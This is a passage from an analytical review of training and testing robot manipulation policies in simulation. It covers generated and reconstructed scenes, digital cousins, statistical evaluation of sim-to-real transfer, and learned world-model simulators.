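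On a real arm, the main policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place attempts in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model's design, the team also trained a model with the same architecture as π0 on the simulated data. It succeeded in about 47% of attempts, while π0, trained on real data, succeeded in 9.2%.

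Part of MolmoBot's lead came from camera placement. The real dataset used to adapt π0 and π0.5 to this robot was recorded mostly with cameras over the robot's shoulder, whereas the simulated data uses many camera positions. In the kitchen, where the camera was over the shoulder, π0.5 succeeded in 63% of attempts and MolmoBot in 70%. With 30 attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Varying the camera position is easy in any simulator, however the scenes were made.

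*MolmoB0T* shows that a policy trained without generated scenes can transfer well to real pick-and-place tasks. Nobody has yet trained the same policy once in generated scenes and once in an equal number of rule-assembled scenes, then compared the results on a physical robot. Comparing MolmoBot's 79% with the 75% of Choi and colleagues is meaningless because the robots, tasks and training methods differ.

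The two projects' results also seem to disagree about how much the number of scenes matters. In separate experiments on picking up objects, *MolmoB0T* varied the number of environments while keeping the total at 50,000 demonstrations. This had little effect in simulation or on the real arm, but adding demonstrations from the same 5,000 environments helped.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, each new scene brought a new background, new objects and a new instruction. MolmoBot's pipeline can put thousands of different objects into the same rooms, so a policy may get most of the useful variety without a new environment. Each MolmoBot environment also has several rooms, so even the smallest set may already have exceeded the 25 to 50 scenes at which Choi and colleagues' results levelled off. And each policy had only 30 real attempts, too few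 to detect a difference of 15 points reliably. Most likely, policies benefit from the first few dozen surroundings, and after that more from practice and new object shapes than from new rooms.

If so, generative models can help training more by making objects than by arranging them. Making objects can also cut costs more, because scripts already arrange scenes very quickly. *Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) sped up a tool that took about ten seconds to arrange one tabletop scene. *Sceniris* tests many positions at once on a graphics processor and is at least 234 times faster. The team trained no robot in these scenes, but the speeds suggest that the supply of layouts is no longer a serious constraint.

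### Generated objects against library objects

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of objects in more than 5,000 attempts on physical robots. In its system, an AI agent looks at pictures of mugs on the web and writes a program that can produce many different mugs, with adjustable values for features such as body height and handle shape. A second agent looks for common kinds of mug that the program can't yet make. A third checks the geometry, for example that the handle is a closed loop, because the robot will have to hang the mug up.

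A two-armed robot learned three tasks: putting a pot on a cooktop, passing a mug from one hand to the other and hanging it on a stand, and putting a charger in a drawer, which it had to open first and close afterwards. To isolate the effect of the objects, Dai and colleagues took 40 objects from each source, had a person record three simulated demonstrations with each object, and used the same software to generate more demonstrations from those recordings.

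Policies trained on objects from the agent-written programs performed best on the real robot. They beat policies trained on individually made GPT-6 Astra objects by 41.5% on average, and those trained on objects from Articraft, which also makes objects one at a time, by 48.3%. They also beat policies trained on objects from RoboCasa, a curated library, and in simulation they did so even on RoboCasa objects that were in neither training set. Policies trained on digital cousins made with the system of Ranawaka and colleagues came closest.

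This is the best evidence so far that generated objects can improve real performance beyond what a library offers. It also shows that generating objects isn't enough by itself. When the systems that generate objects one at a time had to produce many mugs, they made irregular bodies or nearly identical handles. People ranked Articraft's objects about as varied as those from the programs, but less realistic across 20 categories. RoboCasa's weakness was coverage, and it had no chargers.

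Dai and colleagues then increased the number of objects from 10 to 160, using one human demonstration per task, which an agent adapted to each new shape. The average real-world score was 57.6% with 10 objects, and with 160 the score was above 96% on all three tasks. But the number of training demonstrations also grew, from 1,000 to 16,000 per task, so the improvement could have come from more shapes, more demonstrations, or both.

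The movements in the demonstrations also mattered. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote to perform the tasks succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on their demonstrations failed almost completely on the real robot, even though the objects were the same as in training. The programs paused at odd moments, moved at uneven speeds, and often reached for an object when the wrist camera couldn't see it, and the success rate in simulation didn't capture these flaws.

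### Doors, drawers and longer tasks

Objects with moving parts are harder to generate, because a hinge in slightly the wrong place can stop a door from opening. In *RFW-A*, Lyu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents write one program per category, and used the programs to make 402,410 objects with joints, from cabinets to folding rulers. Each program cost an average of $10.62 in model fees. Spread over 200 objects, that is about five cents per object, compared with $1.24 when an agent built each object separately.

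The experiments covered five real tasks: opening and closing a cabinet door, straightening a folding ruler, folding a chair, pressing a toaster lever and closing a pair of doors. For each task, a policy was trained on 500 simulated demonstrations with the generated object most similar to the real one. The robot succeeded in 31 of 50 attempts when all the demonstrations for a task used that one object. When edited versions of the object replaced it in some of the 500 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 36 attempts with four edited versions and 40 with nine.

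The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so more practice alone can't explain the gain, though it might explain the one Dai and colleagues found. But nine extra successes in 50 attempts is barely more than chance would plausibly produce. The edits could also make the simulated object more like the real one, so the benefit may have come from a better match as well as from variety. Lyu and colleagues didn't compare their objects with hand-made ones.

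Results with real doors are weaker when the robot also has to move around. A version of MolmoBot on a wheeled, two-armed robot opened doors in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but in only two of nine real ones. The robot had trouble grasping handles on the right side of a door, which were rare in its training data, so training on more varied doors could help. Hardware faults, which more varied doors would not fix, affected five of the nine real attempts.

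Developers can already generate much larger places than these policies have been trained in. *EmbodiedGen V2* makes houses with several rooms, using a model to choose the type of room and how cluttered it should be, and an older, rule-based method to arrange the furniture. *SceneSmith* produced an entire community centre from a 151-word description, although it takes objects with moving parts from an existing dataset. *SceneSmith* uses its scenes to evaluate policies, and *EmbodiedGen V2* reports no real-robot results from training in its multi-room houses. Putting a charger away in a drawer is the closest thing to a household chore that robots in these experiments learned in simulation and then carried out on real hardware.

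## Experiments with scenes reconstructed from real places

A developer who reconstructs a real table in simulation can measure how the copy differs from the original and run the same policy on both, which isn't possible with a scene generated from text because it has no original. Reconstruction can therefore help test policies as well as train them. Ranawaka and colleagues, from NVIDIA and four universities, tried both with SimFoundry, their system for turning a video into a simulated scene.

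### From one video to a working scene

SimFoundry reconstructs a scene from a phone video of a table. It uses the first frame as its main picture, so filming should start where the whole scene is visible. One model estimates the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, which turns the picture into a 3D point cloud. Another model finds the surface the objects stand on, and from that, which way is up.

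A vision-language model then lists the objects. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the first object and cuts it out. Other models fill the hole in the picture and the depth map with a guess at what was behind the object. SimFoundry repeats this until only the background remains. Removing objects one at a time helps with objects that are partly hidden behind others.

A 3D generator turns each cut-out into a mesh (a surface made of small triangles) and fills in the sides that the camera did not capture. SimFoundry then searches for the position, rotation and size at which the mesh best fits the point cloud.

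Objects with moving parts need more steps. The vision-language model identifies the parts and their joints, such as a hinge for a microwave door or a slide for a drawer. A separate model divides the mesh into segments, usually too many, and the vision-language model groups the segments that belong to the same part. It then writes code to place each joint, for example along the left edge of the door. A simulator moves the joint, and a second vision-language model scores a video of the movement and suggests corrections until the score is high enough.

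Finally, a program splits each object into convex pieces for computing contact, and the vision-language model estimates mass and friction. Small errors in position can leave two objects overlapping, and a simulator may then fling them apart. To prevent this, SimFoundry runs the simulation until the objects settle, resetting every object's speed to zero after each step, and saves that arrangement. The mass and friction are still guesses, as they are in text-generated scenes, but here someone could check the mass by weighing the real object.

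The whole process takes about five minutes per object on one consumer graphics card. Automatically making a photorealistic background adds about 90 minutes, though this can run on a second card at the same time. In 12 test scenes, the average error in an object's position was 6 mm when nothing blocked the view and 18 mm when objects hid much of each other. Three minutes of optional manual adjustment per object reduced these errors to 4 and 7 mm. The scenes in the robot experiments all had a few minutes of manual adjustment.

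SimFoundry assumes that everything rests on one flat surface, so it can reconstruct a cluttered table but not a full set of shelves or a whole kitchen.

### From twins to cousins

The reconstruction is a digital twin. A policy trained only there encounters one mug in one small area, so SimFoundry also makes variations of the scene, called digital cousins.

For an object cousin, a vision-language model divides the mug into parts, such as the handle and body, and proposes a change to one of them. An image model edits the picture, a check rejects implausible results, and SimFoundry makes a new mesh from the edited one. Scene cousins change how objects are arranged, using relations such as "left of" and "on top of", so a spoon beside a plate might end up on the plate. Task cousins keep the scene but give the robot a different task. The vision-language model proposes tasks along with goals the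 simulator can check, such as the tennis ball being inside the bowl.

People still have to demonstrate the movements. For each task, someone steers the robot through 10 to 15 demonstrations, and a program called MimicGen splices pieces of them together to make many more.

### Results on physical robots

The experiments used DROID, a common laboratory set-up with a single arm, and a two-armed robot called YAM. The best results after training only in simulation were 99% success for YAM at putting a pot on a stove and 100% for the single arm at stacking a bowl and cup on a plate. The single arm's training started from a version of π0.5 that already succeeded at the stacking task 48% of the time. A single set of 25 pass-or-fail attempts, the standard number in these experiments, can't produce a score of 99%, so that score may include partial credit or more attempts.

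Simulated data alone helped much less on tasks that involved opening and closing something. The table shows success on the physical arm for three versions of π0.5.

| Task | Simulated data only | Real data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Put a cup in a lidded bin | 20% | 48% | 96% |

Ranawaka and colleagues present the rise from 60% to 92% on the marker task as the benefit of adding real data to simulated data. Their detailed results show that the 60% policy was trained only on 50 real demonstrations, so the 32-point gain came from adding simulated data. The policy trained only on simulated data reached 20%, 72 points below the policy trained on both. Each kind of data supplied something the other lacked, but the 50 real demonstrations alone produced a better policy than all the simulated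 ones. The experiment doesn't show whether another 50 real demonstrations would have helped as much as the simulated data did.

Success was much lower when one policy had to learn many tasks. The vision-language model proposed 13 tasks from a single cluttered scene, and most involved putting a small object in or on something. People recorded ten demonstrations of each task, and MimicGen expanded these to 100 per task. Training on this data raised average success on the physical robot from 28% to 46%.

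On seven tasks that weren't in the training data, the same policy scored 26%, the same as before. A second policy, which started from the general version of π0.5, scored 29%. Almost none of what the robots learned from the tasks they practised carried over to new ones. Household robots would need to handle new tasks, so these scores matter more for the timing of robot automation than the 99% and 100%.

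### Which cousin gains came from hardware

According to the SimFoundry abstract, object, scene and task cousins improved the average real-world success of policies trained in simulation by 17, 21 and 40 points. The appendix supports this only for object cousins. The gains of 21 and 40 points are averages from the six comparisons for scene cousins and the three for task cousins, all of which were run in simulation.

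For object cousins, the appendix lists 12 comparisons on hardware, with an average gain of 15 points. The largest gain was with pots that weren't in YAM's training data, for which nine cousins raised success from 14% to 64%. YAM's policies always trained on 1,000 demonstrations, divided equally among the objects, so unlike in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the gain can't have come from more data.

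But the improvement was erratic. With zero, one, three and nine cousins, success on the unfamiliar pots was 14%, 38%, 16% and 64%. On the bin task with unfamiliar objects, it was 2%, 17%, 14% and 8%. More variety probably helps, but these results are too noisy to show how many cousins a developer should make.

*RoboCousin* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared cousins with a single twin on a physical two-armed robot. Cousins raised success from 0% to 55% at picking up an eyeglass case, from 50% to 70% at standing a bottle upright, and from 20% to 25% at placing a mouse pad, but lowered it from 40% to 35% at putting a spray bottle in a basket. All the rates are multiples of five, which suggests 20 attempts each, so few that only the first difference is clearly more than chance. The eyeglass-case twin produced no successes, so it may also have been a poor reconstruction, in which case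 lack of variety wasn't the main problem.

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. The team used World Labs' Marble to reconstruct a room from a panoramic photograph and then restyle it. Two low-cost robot arms set tableware, opened a microwave and folded cloth, with 20 real-world attempts per task in each condition. All the policies in the table were trained on 100 demonstrations.

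| Training data | Success in unseen scenes | Success with unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 from the twin | 33% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real, 50 from cousins | 55% | 48% |

Replacing half of the real demonstrations with cousins worked better than keeping them all, but using the twin instead brought no benefit. When Lu and colleagues varied only the scene, success in unseen scenes was still 53%, which is some evidence from real robots in favor of scene cousins. However, these cousins changed the style and furnishing of a room, while SimFoundry's change the arrangement of objects on a table.

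Ordinary domain randomisation, with random lighting and textures, accounts for more than half of the gain in unseen scenes. The remaining seven points could be due to chance, because each average covers only 60 attempts.

In *From Seeing to Simulating*, an earlier version of this work, Lu, Shen and colleagues kept the 50 real demonstrations of setting tableware and gradually added 1,000 from cousins. The success rate in real-world tests with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar scenes rose from 10% to 85%. The amount of data and its variety grew together, so either could have caused the improvement, though a robot owner might not care which did. The later version uses scripts to record demonstrations in simulation, so a person doesn't have to steer the robot each time.

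### Why testing is a separate cost

Training a policy produces many versions, called checkpoints, and later ones aren't always better, so a developer has to test them. In the SimFoundry experiments, Ranawaka and colleagues trained single-arm policies for 10,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 1,000. Testing all ten checkpoints 25 times each on hardware would take 250 attempts per task, and someone would have to put the objects back after each attempt. The researchers instead tested the checkpoints in simulation and ran only the best one on the robot.

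Cheaper training scenes don't reduce the cost of testing policies on hardware, and may increase it by letting developers train more policies. Hardware tests also can't run in parallel without more robots.

Researchers mostly respond by running few tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 real attempts. If a policy succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 39% to 79%, so a developer comparing two policies could easily pick the worse one.

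Older simulated benchmarks aren't a good substitute. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several VLAs for LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, and nearly all scored between 90% and 95%. The same models' performance on physical robots ranged from poor to good.

### How to measure whether a simulator is a good test

Researchers run several policies in both the real scene and its simulated copy, then compare the scores using two measures. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

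*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, *y*ᵢ is its simulated success rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, one finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real-world success between it and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is best. An invented example with three policies shows how this works.

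| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real difference from a misranked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.20 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.20 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The simulator ranks B ahead of A, although A is really 20 points better. It ranks C correctly. The MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13, and *r* is 0.89. A developer who relied on this simulator would choose B and get a success rate 20 points lower than A's.

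Both measures can be perfect even when the simulated success rates are wrong. If the simulator had given 45%, 35% and 10%, exactly half the real rates, *r* would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. Such a simulator could be used to choose the best policy but not to predict how often it will fail.

### SimFoundry as a test, and the comparison with PolaRiS

Ranawaka and colleagues compared success in SimFoundry's simulations with real success on seven tasks. They tested five kinds of policy: π0, π0.5, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, and DreamZero, a model that predicts future video along with actions. The average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. A developer who chose between these policies by their SimFoundry scores would seldom have picked one that did much worse in reality than the alternative.

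Success rates often differed widely between simulation and reality. When stacking dishes, π0 succeeded in 100% of real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones. On the marker task, it succeeded in 48% of real attempts and 4% of simulated ones. Simulated success rates were usually too low on the three hardest tasks, probably because small visual or physical differences disrupted the policies.

Those three tasks also had only three policies each. With three policies, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.9 or higher about one time in seven. The other four tasks are better evidence because they had five policies each, and their correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.995.

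PolaRiS, developed by Jain and colleagues, also turns videos of real places into test scenes. Each scene takes under 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. In the comparison by Ranawaka and colleagues, SimFoundry's average correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS. Most policies almost always failed in the PolaRiS scenes, so their scores varied little. On the bin task, all three policies scored zero, so the correlation was undefined.

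But that comparison omitted a step that PolaRiS depends on. Jain and colleagues first train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations, from scenes and tasks not used in the tests, to get it used to how the simulator looks. With this step, they found an average correlation of 0.9 across six real environments, and at least 0.81 in each. Without it, they also found the correlation too low to rank policies accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues left the step out because they wanted to test policies without changing them.

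SimFoundry has an advantage for a developer who can't or doesn't want to retrain a policy. But the comparison doesn't show which system is better when each is used as intended. The two figures of about 0.9 also aren't directly comparable, because PolaRiS gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and SimFoundry counts only complete successes, which are harder to predict.

Lu and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.91, for their reconstructed rooms. Their calculation combines easy conditions with hard ones, such as unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar scenes, so some of the correlation arises because hard conditions predictably lower success in both simulation and reality.

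### World Labs' one-hour runs

World Labs makes the boldest claims for reconstruction in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026). It published them on 28 July, a week after SceniX, a robot simulation company it had acquired, joined World Labs. Its support for SimFoundry's results isn't fully independent, since its founder, Fei-Fei Li, also co-wrote the SimFoundry paper.

In five demonstrations, robots worked for an hour without human intervention. One routed a power cord around a refrigerator, one plugged and unplugged cables, one moved test tubes, and two picked single markers or pencils out of a pile. Simulators handle bending objects such as cables badly, and the experiments with text-generated scenes used rigid or jointed objects instead. World Labs says the policies had no real-world training data, but it records real demonstrations of a task when building the simulation.

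In a separate test of whether simulation can rank policies, two robot arms passed a cube from one to the other. Each checkpoint had 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, half of them with the cube outside the range of positions used in training. World Labs reports that the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, and succeeded and failed in similar regions. The test used four times as many real attempts per checkpoint as the SimFoundry experiments, but covered only one task.

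The company doesn't state a success rate for any of the one-hour tasks, or how many times the robot completed the task in that hour. Without that count, the hour is hard to interpret, because a slow robot has fewer chances to fail. The company also doesn't say whether the hour-long runs were typical or the best of several. It gives no correlation figure for the cube test, and no time or cost for reconstructing a scene.

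### How many trials show that failures are rare

Suppose a buyer wants a robot that fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 1,000 small jobs a day, that could still mean almost one failure a day. How many attempts without a failure would convince the buyer?

If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To show at 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, this chance has to be at most 5% for a robot that fails exactly 0.1% of the time:

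0.999ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 attempts are therefore needed if none fail, and about 4,700 if one fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement learning policies, uses the same formula in reverse to bound the failure rate. After *N* attempts without a failure, the rate is below 1 − δ^(1/*N*), where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The same formula can be applied to the one-hour runs. If a robot finished a cable task every 30 seconds, an hour would contain 120 successes, and its failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. If each task took two minutes, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. SimFoundry's perfect score in 25 attempts at stacking dishes is compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

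At one minute per attempt, including the reset, 3,000 attempts take 50 hours. At the $115 an hour assumed earlier for staffed robot time, that costs about $5,700, which is affordable for one task. For 100 tasks it would cost about $570,000, and the developer would have to pay again after retraining the policy, since the new version might fail in new ways. The attempts also have to resemble the robot's future work, because 3,000 successes in one kitchen are only weak evidence that the robot will succeed in another.

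The same test is far cheaper with a software agent. At three cents per attempt, as in the WebArena example, 3,000 attempts cost $90, and they can all run at once.

### Whether simulated trials can stand in for real ones

A simulator could easily run 3,000 or even 3 million attempts. If none failed, that would show that failures are rare in the simulator. To draw a conclusion about the physical robot, a developer also has to know how often the simulator is wrong, which only real attempts can show.

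Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial. They simulate many set-ups, run a random sample of them on the robot as well, and use the paired results to correct the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

real success ≈ average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated attempts. In 50 other set-ups, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot. Simulation overestimates success by 8 points in those set-ups, so the corrected estimate of the robot's success rate is 72%. With one policy trained for a single task and a version of π0, this approach needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for the same precision, so most of the hardware work remains. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) also aims to reduce, but not eliminate, the real tests needed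 for a performance guarantee.

The saving probably gets smaller as robots become more reliable. Suppose a policy fails with probability *p*, the simulator and the robot disagree in a share *d* of pairs, and the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. The variance of the correction is then *d*/*n* for *n* pairs, while *n* real attempts without a simulator give a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In this simplified case, simulation helps only if *d* is smaller than *p*(1 − *p*). If the policy fails 30% of the time, the simulator can be wrong in up to 21% of individual attempts and still be useful. If the policy fails 0.1% of the time, the simulator has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts, and showing that it is this accurate would take about 3,000 paired real attempts.

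Existing simulators fall far below that standard. The 0.911 correlation compares the success rates of whole policies, so it doesn't show whether a simulator meets it. Ranawaka and colleagues deliberately didn't match the starting positions of individual real and simulated attempts, so their data can't show how often their outcomes agree. A simulator with guessed friction values may also miss the rare slips that matter most to a buyer.

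Simulated trials are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a policy drops the cube in one corner of the simulated table, a developer can test that corner on the real robot, fix the problem and avoid wasting hardware time on a bad checkpoint. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick checks like this during development, but say it doesn't fully replace real tests.

Robots already at work could supply the missing trials. A hundred of them, each making one attempt a minute, would make 3,000 attempts in half an hour. But customers would first have to accept robots that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

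## Experiments with simulators learned from recordings

A learned simulator is trained on recordings of a robot at work, so it doesn't need the shape, mass and friction value that a physics simulator requires for every object. Researchers have used learned simulators to train policies, test them and produce demonstrations. One objection is that a learned simulator requires the same scarce robot recordings that simulation was supposed to replace.

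### How a learned simulator predicts

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe a small learned simulator that runs on one consumer graphics card. An encoder compresses each camera image, 128 pixels on a side, into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. A second network takes the most recent latents and the robot's action and predicts the next latent:

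*z*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *F*(*z*ₜ₋ₕ, …, *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *z* is a latent, *a* is the action and *h* is the number of earlier frames the network uses. A decoder turns the new latent back into an image. The program then adds the new latent to the list of recent ones, drops the oldest and repeats. The network has no setting for mass or friction, so it can predict that a heavy mug moves differently from a light one only if the recordings show that difference.

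A person can steer the simulated arms live and use them to pick up a simulated mug. To reset the scene, they load another starting image.

Learned simulators run more slowly than physics simulators. Interactive World Simulator predicts 15 frames a second from recordings made at 10 frames a second, so it runs at about 1.5 times real time. The physics simulator of Szot and colleagues ran at about 106 times real time per processor. Learned simulators therefore make a world cheaper to build but each attempt in it more expensive. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for a processor, a one-minute attempt at real-time speed costs about four cents, still far less than a minute of teleoperation.

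### How small errors build up

Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors carry forward. Suppose every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by *g*. After *n* steps the total is

*e*ₙ = ε(1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹) = ε(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1)

After 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten frames a second, the total is 200ε if *g* is 1, about 632ε if *g* is 1.01, and about 87ε if *g* is 0.99. Whether a long run stays usable depends mostly on whether the network slightly amplifies or slightly corrects the errors in its input.

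To encourage the network to correct errors, Wang, Syed and colleagues add a little random noise to the earlier frames during training, so it learns to predict well from imperfect input. Their simulator then ran for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down. The output still looked like a robot and a table, but that is a weaker result than matching what the real objects would have done.

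*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger model from NVIDIA, with a fast version that trains on its own earlier predictions for the same reason. In one-minute runs, the fast version's typical pixel error was still about 22% of the full brightness range. The slower version's error was about 9% in tests of around five seconds on other recordings. Pixel error exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an arm drawn slightly out of place counts as wrong in every pixel it covers.

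In reinforcement learning, a policy can also earn rewards for events that the model predicts but that would not happen in reality. *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the reward using an estimate of how reliable the predicted frames are.

### Actions missing from the recordings

Most robot recordings show skilled people succeeding. A policy in training makes mistakes, such as closing the gripper too early or knocking over a cup, and a simulator trained only on successes has few examples of what happens next. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) took models trained on expert demonstrations and tested them on a wider range of valid actions. The models did worse on these actions, predicting arm movements that didn't match the commands or producing incoherent images.

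Failed contact is especially hard to predict. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a grasp or push went wrong, existing models barely did better than predicting that nothing would change. Such errors could badly mislead reinforcement learning. If the gripper misses a cup by a centimetre and the model shows the cup rising anyway, training makes the bad grasp more likely.

Developers can add examples of failures to the training data, but they often generate these examples with programmed physics. *Beyond the Happy Path* introduced a dataset of 62,000 simulated attempts, including deliberate failures that would be slow or unsafe to stage on a robot. Training on it reduced errors in objects' predicted positions by 28%, and by 35% for objects left out of this extra training. Predictions also improved modestly on real videos of failures. *ProWorld* (2026) takes its failures from a physics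 simulator too. Learned simulators may therefore reproduce some of the contact errors of programmed physics, which they were meant to avoid.

Wang, Syed and colleagues instead recorded people handling the objects freely, without a task to complete. They also restricted how the arms could move, for instance by keeping the grippers in one plane when pushing a block. This leaves fewer unfamiliar actions for the model to handle, but also fewer for any policy that practises in it.

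### Predicting 3D instead of video

A video model predicts flat images, so its views from the robot's wrist and from the front may disagree. The 3D World Simulator, which Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) present in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, predicts the 3D scene instead. It was published in November as the successor to Interactive World Simulator, by an overlapping team.

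Three fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists measure colour and depth, producing a cloud of up to 300,000 points. An encoder sorts the points into voxels, small boxes on a fixed grid, and compresses the result to 32 × 16 × 32 cells with eight numbers each. The grid covers 52 by 32 by 28 cm, so each cell is about 1 to 2 cm across. A second network predicts the next grid from the last five grids and the robot's action. A decoder then divides occupied cells into finer voxels and turns those into particles, soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle.

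The design uses voxels for prediction because points in a cloud have no fixed order and their number changes from frame to frame, whereas grid cells stay in place. The particles restore detail that the coarse cells lose. Touch sensors on the fingertips add particles at the sensors' locations. The simulator makes 50 predictions a second on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090.

In 200-step predictions on six two-armed tasks, the simulator's errors were smaller than those of the best of three video models, by 26% for 3D shape and 37% for touch readings. But three older 3D models, which track individual points, had larger shape errors than any of the video models. Tracking works badly when a hand or a fold of cloth hides the points, so an explicit 3D representation isn't enough by itself for accurate predictions.

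Interactive World Simulator did surprisingly badly in this comparison, with a typical pixel error of about 23% of the brightness range, compared with 5% in its own paper. In the new test it had to predict several views and depth, and it trained on about 200 recordings per task instead of 600. The comparison doesn't show which change raised the error, but a small learned simulator that works well in one set-up may need considerable work in another.

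3D World Simulator needs several depth cameras, and someone has to define a box that will contain all the relevant action. The room and any part of the arms outside the box come from separate 3D models. Wang, Chou and colleagues warn on the project page that the cloth "will look strange" if a user moves the arms to positions the training data doesn't cover.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), announced in September, also produces explicit 3D, but the user controls a camera instead of a robot. Atlas takes text, images, video and 3D as input and generates the view from any chosen position, in videos of up to a minute. Two or three photographs are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, which could make digital twins quicker to capture. For robotics, the announcement links to the company's one-hour robot runs, but these were published five weeks before Atlas, so they don't show what the new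 model adds.

### Training on simulated demonstrations

If a learned simulator is accurate enough, demonstrations recorded in it should be as useful as real ones. Wang, Syed and colleagues tested this with 100 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded on the robot, in the learned simulator, or partly in each. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block (once on a real table and once in a physics simulator), sweeping up a pile of small pieces, putting a mug on a plate, and threading a rope through clips. The table gives average scores, with partial credit, for three of the four policy types.

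| Policy | 100 simulated demonstrations | 100 real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The source of the data made little difference for the first two policies, which learn the task from scratch. π0.5 lost almost 16 points, and its score generally rose with the share of real data. This gap matters because most current work starts from pretrained VLAs like π0.5, although Wang, Syed and colleagues describe all the results as comparable. Each policy had only ten attempts per real task and data mixture, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

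Wang, Chou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 3D World Simulator with four policy types and three tasks, again using 100 demonstrations from each source. In one task, the robot had to plug two parts together while one hand hid the socket from the only camera. Policies trained on simulated images and touch readings did about as well as those trained on real ones, and much better than policies trained on real images without touch. The predicted touch readings were evidently accurate enough to guide the plug. The other two tasks, folding a cloth and pushing the T, had a lenient standard. An attempt succeeded if the object and its target shared more than 60% of the area they covered together.

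In both projects, policies that did better in the simulator also tended to do better on the robot, as with SimFoundry.

### Practice inside a video model

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a video model, because the policy chooses its own actions and can exploit the model's mistakes. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared training in a video model with training in a physics simulator, and measured the results on a real robot. The policy was a version of the vision-language-action model OpenVLA that had already been trained on the BridgeV2 demonstrations.

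Each practice run starts from a single image and an instruction. The policy acts for up to 40 steps in the video model, and GPT-4o looks at the predicted frames and gives a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy makes eight attempts from the same start, and training weights each one by

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and training skips the group. The whole process took four processors one to two days.

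The table shows success on the robot, with 50 attempts per task after practice in the video model.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in SimplerEnv | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The video model's advantage on the eggplant tasks is too large to be chance. It appeared even though practice in SimplerEnv included digital twins of the test scenes, while practice in the video model didn't include the test tasks. But the two kinds of practice also differed in their rewards and range of scenes. Sharma and colleagues gave the original policy partial credit in SimplerEnv because it rarely finished a task there.

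The experiment therefore doesn't show that learned physics is more accurate than programmed physics. It also doesn't compare the video model with a large set of generated scenes, such as the 100 that Choi and colleagues used to improve a policy also trained on BridgeV2.

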